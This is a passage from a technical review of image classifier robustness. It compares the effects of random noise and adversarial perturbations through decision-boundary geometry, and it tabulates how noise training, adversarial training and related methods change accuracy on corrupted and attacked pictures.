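- Where the regions of three classes meet, the overall boundary has a sharp corner. This is mostly harmless, because the theorem needs only the boundary between each pair of classes to be smooth, and even linear classifiers have such corners.
- Some classifiers give one class small pockets of the space and leave all the rest to the other. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard observed this in support vector machines with a radial kernel, an older type of classifier that compares a picture with stored examples. A picture just outside a pocket is close to an error, but random noise may never hit the pocket, however strong it is.
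- A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most pictures. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that a flat-boundary model only partly explains why small patterns of this kind exist, and that the explanation also needs curvature.

The panda may be another case. If the boundary with "miniature poodle" were flat, the rate of those errors would place it at distance 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 that the targeted search found. But if the boundary with "indri" were flat and at 0.024, the distance of the "indri" error, the model would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Ford and colleagues mention only the "miniature poodle" errors, so the indri region probably bends away from the panda or forms a narrow pocket.

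Later studies of boundary shape also report mixed results. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that boundaries near natural images tend to bend one way more than the other. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that the boundary is strongly curved in some slices around an image and flat in others. In most slices along random directions, the boundary is far away. Random noise mainly falls in slices like these, which helps explain why a model that treats the boundary as flat can predict the noise's effect well even when the boundary is curved elsewhere.

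### Tests on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law on three convolutional networks: the small, early LeNet and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, first in the full space and then in a random subspace. The table gives the measured ratio of the two lengths divided by the predicted ratio, so 1 means the prediction was exact. The ± values are standard deviations.

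| Network and data | 1/4 of the dimensions | 1/36 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, so the law was accurate to within 10%. The spread was widest for the digits, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight. The smallest subspace in the table had 1% of the dimensions, so these figures support the law for partly random perturbations but provide little evidence about purely random noise.

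Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues repeated the test with newer networks, including a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They limited PGD attacks to random subspaces of different sizes and recorded how often the attacks succeeded. The square-root law again described the results when they measured perturbations by straight-line length. When they instead limited the largest change to any single color value, the factor was $d/m$ without the square root, so an attacker searching 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation 100 times as large. In these experiments, success fell substantially only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions.

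Attackers already exploit this. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites SimBA, an attack that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000 in an ImageNet picture and succeeds more than 98% of the time.

For purely random noise, the most direct evidence comes from Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They keep the length of the noise fixed instead of its standard deviation. If a picture is at distance $D$ from a flat boundary and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius $r \ge D$, they prove that

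$$\mathbb{P}[\text{error}] \le \tfrac12\left(1-\frac{D^2}{r^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

This probability shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, whereas $\Phi(-D/\sigma)$ does not depend on $d$. The two results agree because noise of fixed length $r$ has a standard deviation of about $r/\sqrt d$ per pixel, which shrinks as $d$ grows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar effect in linear regression, in which the loss of performance from random perturbations vanishes in high dimensions but the loss from worst-case ones does not. These results describe how hard it is to find an adversarial perturbation by chance. They do not mean that high-resolution pictures are safe from sensor noise, which keeps the same strength per pixel.

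Sutton and colleagues attacked pictures and then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each picture for which the attack had succeeded. The last two columns give the share of these pictures on which at least one random perturbation caused an error, when the perturbations could be up to 5 or 10 times as long as the successful attack. On every dataset except ImageNet, each network distinguished only two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

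| Test pictures | Color values | Fooled by the attack | Random, 5 times as long | Random, 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | 1.4% |

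Random perturbations rarely caused errors on the large ImageNet pictures, even after 2,000 attempts at ten times the length of the chosen perturbation. This fits the theory qualitatively, but the CIFAR-10 results do not fit a flat boundary. At ten times the distance, the bound is about one error in ten million draws, so 2,000 draws should cause errors on at most 0.02% of the pictures, but they did so on 40.6%. The boundaries may bend toward the pictures, or the attack, which followed a single direction per picture, may have missed closer errors. If the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about 1.6, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate.

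Sutton and colleagues also describe an exception to their result. If the typical distance to the boundary shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows, the chance of a random error can stay constant. The large gap between random and worst-case perturbations therefore requires the classifier's boundary to stay some distance from typical pictures.

### Several classes and other kinds of noise

With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. In the earlier example of panda scores, "indri" was 3 points behind and "poodle" was 6 points behind. Suppose the gap to "indri" closes by 10 points per unit of length and the gap to "poodle" by 30. The distances to the boundaries are then 0.3 and 0.2, so the "poodle" boundary is nearer even though "poodle" has the lower score. Robustness therefore depends on both the margin and how quickly noise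 can change the scores.

The error probabilities for separate classes can't simply be added either, since one noisy copy may cross two boundaries at once. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, solve this with a bell curve in several dimensions that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. The result is exact for linear classifiers. For a neural network, they replace the boundaries with flat ones based on the slope of the scores at the clean picture. This approximation gets worse as the noise or the curvature increases, so they also developed a version that stays accurate for larger perturbations. Estimating the same probability by sampling took about 10,000 noisy copies per picture for a small CIFAR-10 network.

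Han and colleagues also show that the noise need not be Gaussian. The change in a margin is a sum of many small contributions. If these are independent and no small group of pixels dominates, the sum is approximately Gaussian in high dimensions, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The formula should therefore also work reasonably well for moderate shot or speckle noise, with a suitable $\sigma$.

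Independence matters more. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, replace $\sigma$ by the standard deviation of the noise in the direction $u$:

$$\sigma_u = \frac{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma\,u}}{\|u\|},$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly the noise in each pair of color values varies together. Independent noise of equal strength spreads its length over all $d$ directions, which gives the factor of about $\sqrt d$. Correlated noise puts more of its length into some directions than others. If these are directions that the classifier uses, the factor is smaller.

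The classifier that adds up pixel values is an extreme example. A random change in overall brightness shifts every pixel by the same amount, so the perturbation points directly toward or away from the boundary. When it points toward the boundary, it can cause an error without being any larger than the worst-case perturbation. The same effect occurs to a lesser degree when processing spreads camera noise over neighboring pixels. Fog and contrast changes are not Gaussian noise, but they also change many pixels together, so the square-root law gives no reason to expect a network to tolerate them.

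### What any classifier with errors in noise must have

The formulas so far depend on the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to image classifiers, holds for any shape. Let $\mu < \tfrac12$ be the probability that a noisy copy of a picture falls into the error set $E$. The median distance from the noisy copies to their nearest error then satisfies

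$$\operatorname{median}\, d(x_{\text{noisy}},E) \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality when $E$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The name comes from an older problem, which is to enclose a given area with the shortest possible fence. The solution is a circle. Under Gaussian noise, the corresponding solution is a flat boundary: among all error sets with the same probability, it leaves the fewest noisy copies close to an error.

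For any classifier with an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. At a given noise level, only a lower error rate can raise this limit. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate below about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues calculate that at $\sigma = 0.6$, a distance of 5 requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$.

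The inequality bounds the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error, but gives no comparable bound for the clean picture. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct everywhere within 5.71 of a clean picture and wrong everywhere beyond. At $\sigma = 0.1$, noise has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. A typical noisy copy is then less than 0.2 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean picture is 5.71 from one. A flat boundary with the same error rate would be only 0.23 from the clean picture. The nearest error can also be closer than that, because a tiny region of errors right beside the clean picture would hardly affect the error rate in noise.

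Connecting noise errors with adversarial examples near clean pictures therefore requires measurements. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the error rate was 1%, and used PGD to search for the distance $D$ from the clean picture to the nearest error. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most pictures were close to the line $D = 2.33\sigma$ that a flat boundary predicts. They also ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, and the median distances to an error were close to the isoperimetric limit for all five networks they examined. PGD gives only upper bounds on these distances, but the results make it unlikely that ordinary networks resemble the sphere in the example above.

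### When the two kinds of robustness rise together

When the decision boundary is nearly flat, noise of a given size causes fewer errors the farther away the boundary is. Accuracy in noise and the distance to the nearest error should therefore rise together. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, both rose in networks trained on noise and in a network trained on attacks.

However, they do not rise at the same rate. Increasing $D$ by only a third, from $2.33\sigma$ to $3.09\sigma$, reduces the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1%. Doubling $D$ from $2.33\sigma$ would reduce it to about one error in 600,000. A method can thus greatly improve accuracy in noise while moving the boundary too little to stop an attacker. This probably partly explains why, as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts, training with random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left almost no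 worst-case robustness.

The size of the benefit against attacks also depends on the data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 66 million pictures of curves and trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. An attack of length 0.15 reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. After training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08, which has a typical length of 4.8, the network kept 92.84% accuracy under the same attack. The benefit was slightly smaller at twice the resolution, with 88.52% accuracy under an attack of length 0.30, which changes each pixel as much as the first attack did.

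Sutton and colleagues found much less benefit on CIFAR-10. Training with even strong noise did not make the networks significantly less vulnerable to attacks, and it greatly reduced their accuracy. Kindermans and Staats had about 55 times as many training pictures as ImageNet contains, all correctly labelled, so they expect noise training to work less well on natural pictures. Sutton and colleagues' result is consistent with that.

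Because the two kinds of robustness are linked, measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is also an easy way to test defenses against attacks. A defense that moves the decision boundary away from the inputs should usually improve this accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in noise, because they had made errors harder for the attack to find without removing those errors.

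A defense can fail this test and still work against small perturbations. Ford and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier that other researchers had trained on attacks. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes. Strong noise pushes some pixels past the rounding threshold, and rounding then enlarges the change to a full switch between black and white. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3, the network's accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. When noise turned random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Rounding makes the network's response to perturbations highly nonlinear, so a flat boundary models it poorly, and its greater robustness to small attacks came with less robustness to noise.

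## What training on noise or on attacks repairs, and what it damages

The digit classifier that rounded its pixels was trained only on small attacks, and it became worse at classifying noisy images. On photographs, training on noise reliably raises accuracy in noise, while training on attacks does so only in some experiments. Both kinds of training can make a network much less accurate on foggy or low-contrast images.

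### The two procedures

A network trains on small batches of pictures. For each batch it computes a loss, a number that is high when the correct classes get low scores, and then adjusts its weights slightly to reduce it. Gaussian augmentation changes the pictures before this happens:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, either a fixed one or one drawn at random below a maximum.
2. Add Gaussian noise of that strength, and cut off any color value that leaves the permitted range from 0 to 1.
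3. Compute the loss on the noisy pictures with their original labels, and update the weights.

The noise is new each time, so the network practically never sees the same noisy copy twice.

Adversarial training replaces the first two steps with an attack. *PRBench* used PGD with ten steps of 2/255 per color value and a total change of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The weights change after every batch, so the attack has to run again for the next one, which makes training slow. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one pass through the training images took 3 seconds with ordinary training or added noise, and 30 seconds with PGD.

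Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $L$ the loss and $y$ the correct label. Gaussian augmentation minimizes the average loss over random perturbations, and adversarial training minimizes the largest loss within a radius $\gamma$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

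### Gains and losses by corruption

Yin and colleagues compared both methods on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, which has more filters per layer than a standard ResNet. The noise level for Gaussian augmentation varied between 0 and 0.1. They also tested AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations, but removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes those corruptions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

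| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
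| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both raised accuracy under noise and frosted-glass blur, but lowered it by about 18 points in fog. Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the metric. Its average accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training, but its mean corruption error was 8% worse with the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. The ordinary network made few errors in fog, so the adversarially trained network's error rate there was 2.7 times as high.

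The damage was greatest at high severity. In 2019 Ford and colleagues found that, under the most severe contrast loss, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 85.7% of pictures correctly, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and a noise-trained one 19.4%. Guessing would give 10%. In the most severe fog, the three networks scored 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%.

The size of the contrast loss is uncertain, though, because it depends on which ordinary network is the reference. Averaged over severities, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network scored 92.2% on contrast, ten points more than the one in the table. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy by 15 points relative to their network, or by 5 relative to the table's. The fog loss is better established because the two ordinary networks scored about the same in fog.

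Gaussian augmentation had similar effects on ImageNet. With corruptions applied in memory, it raised Inception v3's accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27 percentage points but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on the contrast corruption. When the loss of contrast was mild, the noise-trained network was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (66.5% against 68.2%), but at the fourth severity level the gap was much larger (17.3% against 30.7%).

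### Errors that remain in noise

Training a network on noise does not make it as accurate in that noise as an ordinary network is on clean pictures. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15. In that noise, it classified 99.9% of the training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the test pictures, while an ordinary network reached 95% on clean test pictures. Test accuracy was 90.4% with weaker noise (0.075) and 62.2% with stronger noise (0.25). Training accuracy stayed above 99% in both cases.

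The network had probably learned to recognize individual training pictures despite the noise, which helps little with new ones. If so, more training pictures should help more than longer training. This would fit the strong results Kindermans and Staats obtained with 66 million pictures of curves.

The remaining errors were spread across many images. A network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$ misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of about 40% of test images. If the decision boundary near such an image is roughly flat, an error lies within about 0.31 of the clean version, so an attacker can still target many images.

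### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the gains and losses in terms of spatial frequency. Noise hides fine detail, so a network trained on noise learns to ignore that detail and rely on coarse structure, which fog and contrast loss change most. Adversarial training has a similar effect.

In a first test, researchers added a wave pattern of fixed strength to CIFAR-10 pictures, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. When the researchers added random noise limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

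The most convincing test used neither noise nor attacks in training. A network that received its pictures through a filter that removed high frequencies showed much the same pattern:

| Test pictures | Ordinary network | With high frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% |

Relying on coarse structure is therefore enough to produce both the gains and the losses. But noise training must also do something else, because it raised accuracy under shot noise to 92.3%, far higher than the filter did.

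Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency "fog noise", which they built by giving each wave pattern a random strength that matched its typical strength in the fog corruption. The training made the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves but less accurate in actual fog. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. This suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation, because if it were, training on low-frequency noise should have protected against fog.

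The researchers suggest that high and low frequencies are not equivalent. Pictures hold most of their information in the low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore the high ones but needs the low ones. It may also matter that fog noise adds random light and dark patches, while fog mainly weakens existing contrast. Training on noise may teach a network to ignore faint differences in brightness, and fog or contrast loss makes the useful differences faint. This could be why Gaussian augmentation and fog noise both reduced accuracy in fog, but none of these experiments tested this explanation.

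More varied training avoided most of the damage. AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, although its designers had tuned it only for clean accuracy. It scored 14 points lower than Gaussian augmentation on shot noise, however. Varied training also doesn't guarantee better accuracy on a new corruption. A network trained on all the other corruptions the researchers could generate scored 90.6% on fog, barely above the 90.0% from ordinary training.

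### Choosing the noise level

The damage from noise training also depends on how researchers apply it. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, obtained much better results on ImageNet than earlier work. They started from a fully trained ResNet-50, added noise to only half of each batch and tuned the noise level. Training from random weights gave worse results. The best noise level was about 0.5, stronger than the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, at 0.38.

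With this setting, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Part of the gain was expected, since three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, but accuracy on the other 12 also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%, with large gains on frosted-glass blur and pixelation.

When Rusak and colleagues instead matched the training noise to the test by drawing its level from the five that ImageNet-C uses, the network did better on Gaussian noise (67% rather than 58%) but worse on the twelve other corruptions (45.2% rather than 47.1%).

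In these experiments, accuracy on fog fell only from 46% to 44%, and accuracy on contrast stayed at 39%. The clean pictures in each batch may have limited the damage, but the test files probably hid some of it. Rusak and colleagues used the released JPEG files. Ford and colleagues found a loss on fog when the corruption was applied in memory, but it almost disappeared on those files.

### Learning the most harmful noise

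Some kinds of noise harm a network more than Gaussian noise does. Rusak and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to find them. This generator takes Gaussian noise as input and changes its distribution. It treats each pixel separately, so the noise in different pixels stays independent, and a final step scales the result to a fixed length. The generator never receives the picture, so it can learn which distribution of noise does the most damage on average, but it can't tailor a perturbation to a particular picture as PGD does.

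Training alternates between the generator, which tries to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier, which tries to lower it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big],$$

where $p_\phi$ is the distribution of noise produced by a generator with weights $\phi$. Half of each batch is clean, 30% carries noise from the current generator, and 20% carries noise from earlier versions so that the classifier does not forget them. At regular intervals a new generator replaces the old one, which might otherwise get stuck on one kind of noise.

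The researchers increased the strength of a random noise pattern until the network made an error. For the ordinary network, the median noise length at the first error was 39 with Gaussian noise and 16 with learned noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised these figures to 75 and 32. Training against the noise generator raised them to 137 and 95, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

The next table compares the methods on the released ImageNet-C files. The local version of the generator can also correlate the noise in neighboring pixels. Stylized pictures are training photographs redrawn with the textures of paintings.

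| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Without noise types | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 46% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 44% |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 44% |
| Learned noise, local | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% | 44% |
| Local learned noise and stylized pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 55% |

The generator beat well-tuned Gaussian noise by a large margin under noise but by only 0.6 points on the other corruptions. Local noise did better on snow, which it resembles. Only the stylized pictures improved accuracy in fog, which fits the finding that more varied training avoids the losses caused by noise.

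### Adversarial training on larger pictures

Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial training improves accuracy in noise, but their evidence came from CIFAR-10 because they could find no suitable adversarially trained network for ImageNet. When Rusak and colleagues later tested two, both were less accurate on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks of the same design. Accuracy was 29.1% instead of 39.2% for ResNet-50, and 35.0% instead of 45.0% for ResNet-152. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 did about as well as the ordinary one on Gaussian noise, with 35.2% instead of 35.7%, but its accuracy was only 4.6% instead of 49.1% in fog and 9.3% instead of 42.8% on contrast.

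Lower clean accuracy probably explains much of this. On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures by about 15 points, compared with 9 points for the CIFAR-10 network in the first table. A network that misclassifies many more clean pictures has to resist noise much better to match a normally trained network on noisy ones. The CIFAR-10 network did so by a wide margin, but neither of the ImageNet networks did. In both groups of experiments, adversarial training made performance on fog and contrast worse in every comparison.

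Training on noise gave some protection against very small attacks, though far less than training on attacks did. When Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50 networks with changes of at most 0.001 per color value, accuracy was 18.1% for the ordinary network, 28.1% for the one trained on Gaussian noise and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one.

### Defenses that left noise errors in place

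Ford and colleagues tested some defenses that improved neither kind of robustness. Most of these cleaned up the picture before it reached the network. They included JPEG compression, storing fewer brightness levels, smoothing the picture, and removing perturbations with a separate denoising network.

The frequency tests help explain why compression in particular failed. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks are sensitive at almost every frequency, although many researchers had assumed that adversarial perturbations lie in the high ones. JPEG compression discards mainly high-frequency detail, so an attacker can use the frequencies that remain. After adversarial training, successful attacks shifted toward low frequencies, which compression changes very little.

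The handwritten-digit classifier was different because it did resist small attacks. Ford and colleagues tested it on several random disturbances and found one that it handled better than an ordinary network. When they shifted pixels smoothly by random amounts, its accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network. But when they restricted Gaussian noise to the 100 directions in which digits vary most, its accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 63.3%. Rusak and colleagues also found that adversarially trained digit classifiers were less accurate on a set of corrupted digits, whereas training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy to 92.4%, the best result at the time.

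### PRBench

The largest comparison of these training methods is *PRBench*, published in 2025. It covers 229 trained models, seven datasets, ten network designs and 13 training methods. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under several attacks and probabilistic robustness, which they estimated from 100 random perturbations per picture.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness too, and by more than methods designed for that purpose. Networks trained on random noise, however, still had close to zero accuracy under strong attacks. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy, by 11 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Based on these results, they suggest there may be limited practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

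Their scoring makes adversarial training look better than it would to a user who wants correct labels in noise. The score covers only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise, so it ignores errors on clean pictures. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all cases in which the network is right both with and without noise. The last two columns show this product for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under uniform noise that changes each color value by at most 0.03 or 0.12.

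| Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness score, 0.03 | Robustness score, 0.12 | Product, 0.03 | Product, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

By this measure, even ordinary training beat adversarial training by nine points in weak noise. In the strongest noise, adversarial training did far better than ordinary training but only matched Gaussian noise training, which took a tenth as long and lost much less clean accuracy. When the test noise was Gaussian and at the strongest setting, adversarial training did better than Gaussian noise training, with a product of 76.7% compared with 65.8%.

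Large pretrained networks benefited even less from adversarial training. For the largest vision transformer, the product in the strongest uniform noise was 86.7% after ordinary training, 85.6% after adversarial training and 89.1% after training on uniform noise. Adversarial training protects against attacks, which noise training doesn't, but for random noise alone, noise training gave better results in most of these cases.

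*PRBench* also reports that adversarially trained networks lose more robustness between training and test pictures. In weak noise, ResNet-18's robustness score was 11.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures after adversarial training, compared with 4.8 points lower after training on uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A slight change in the weights can change the worst perturbation abruptly, which makes the training loss less smooth. Their upper bound on the difference between training and test loss then contains a term that does not shrink as the number of training pictures grows. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the difference must be larger after adversarial training.

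*PRBench* covers only a small part of what cameras encounter. All its perturbations lie in small norm balls, meaning that no color value changes by more than a set amount. Uniform noise of at most 0.12 has a standard deviation of about 0.07, while the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.38, so the benchmark does not test heavy natural noise. It also includes no fog, blur or contrast loss, the corruptions on which adversarial training did the most damage in earlier experiments.

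### Between the average and the worst case

Some methods minimize a loss between the average and the worst case. One of them uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the random perturbations, for a chosen $\rho$. Suppose that, of ten noisy copies of a picture, eight have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.48 and the largest is 3. The CVaR for the worst 20% is 2, the average of the two highest losses.

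With $\rho = 1$, the method is the same as training on random noise. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the goal approaches that of adversarial training. Training uses the equivalent formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\ \left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(L(x+\delta)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\right),$$

because it avoids sorting the losses and works with standard training software. The best $\alpha$ is the loss that only a share $\rho$ of the perturbations exceed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* has a chapter on this approach, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2022 to balance average and worst-case performance.

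In *PRBench*, CVaR training fell short of both goals. With 20 random perturbations per picture, it gave ResNet-18 a clean accuracy of 89.9% and a robustness score of 68.3% in the strongest uniform noise. Training on one uniform perturbation per picture gave 94.2% and 70.5% and took a twentieth of the time. Even the worst of 20 random perturbations is much milder than an attack. CVaR training seemed to provide real protection under PGD, with 33.5% accuracy, but accuracy was zero under AutoAttack, a standard combination of stronger attacks.

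Another method, AT-PR, uses attacks instead. It runs PGD from several starting points, finds the error surrounded by the largest region of other errors, and trains on that one. Removing large regions of errors should help more against random noise than removing isolated errors. With AT-PR, ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 86.4% and a robustness score of 95.5% in the strongest noise, both better than with ordinary PGD training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.0%, about two points lower than with PGD training. The product of clean accuracy and robustness score was 82.4%, higher than for any method in the table above, but training took five times as long as with PGD.

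A successor from 2026, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, draws attacks at random from a distribution that favors small and damaging perturbations. It then weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$, so extreme examples count for less. In the full theory, these weights exactly cancel the bias toward damaging perturbations, leaving the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is the objective of Gaussian augmentation.

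The practical version uses much weaker weights, because strong ones would make difficult images count for almost nothing. At the suggested value of $\beta = 0.001$, an example with a loss of 10 counts only 1% less than one with a loss of zero. The method therefore stays close to adversarial training with randomized attacks.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method raised probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale from 77.0% with PGD training to 80.6%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Accuracy under PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, probabilistic robustness rose from 46.9% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from the way the method draws its attacks. Without the weights, probabilistic robustness was still 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.8% on CIFAR-100. The main comparison does not include a network trained on random noise, which takes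 much less computation, so it is unclear whether the new method would do better.

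## How a Lipschitz bound limits the effect of noise

Training on noise or attacks changes the images a network learns from, whereas Lipschitz control restricts the network itself. It ensures that a change in the input moves the scores by at most a known multiple of the size of that change. Under random noise, a Lipschitz bound keeps the scores of different noisy copies of an image close together, but it doesn't stop the noise from shifting them all in the same direction.

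### From one layer to the whole network

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. No known algorithm computes it efficiently, even for networks with two layers, so researchers usually work with an upper bound built from the separate layers. If a layer $f_2$ receives the output of a layer $f_1$, then

$$\|f_2(f_1(x))-f_2(f_1(x'))\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|f_1(x)-f_1(x')\| \;\le\; L_2L_1\,\|x-x'\|.$$

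Repeating the step for $K$ layers gives the product bound, $L \le L_1L_2\cdots L_K$.

A linear layer computes $Wx+b$. The bias $b$ cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any input vector. Convolutions are linear too, so the same rule applies. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has a constant of 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, correcting earlier papers that gave 1.

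The product bound can be much too high, because the direction one layer stretches most may be one the next layer shrinks. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Methods based on semidefinite programming, a type of optimization over matrices, give tighter bounds by analyzing the layers together, but they need much more computation.

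Bounds for large networks can be very large even after training designed to keep them low. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with such a method. The network reached 63% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 65,464.

### Clipping and orthogonal layers

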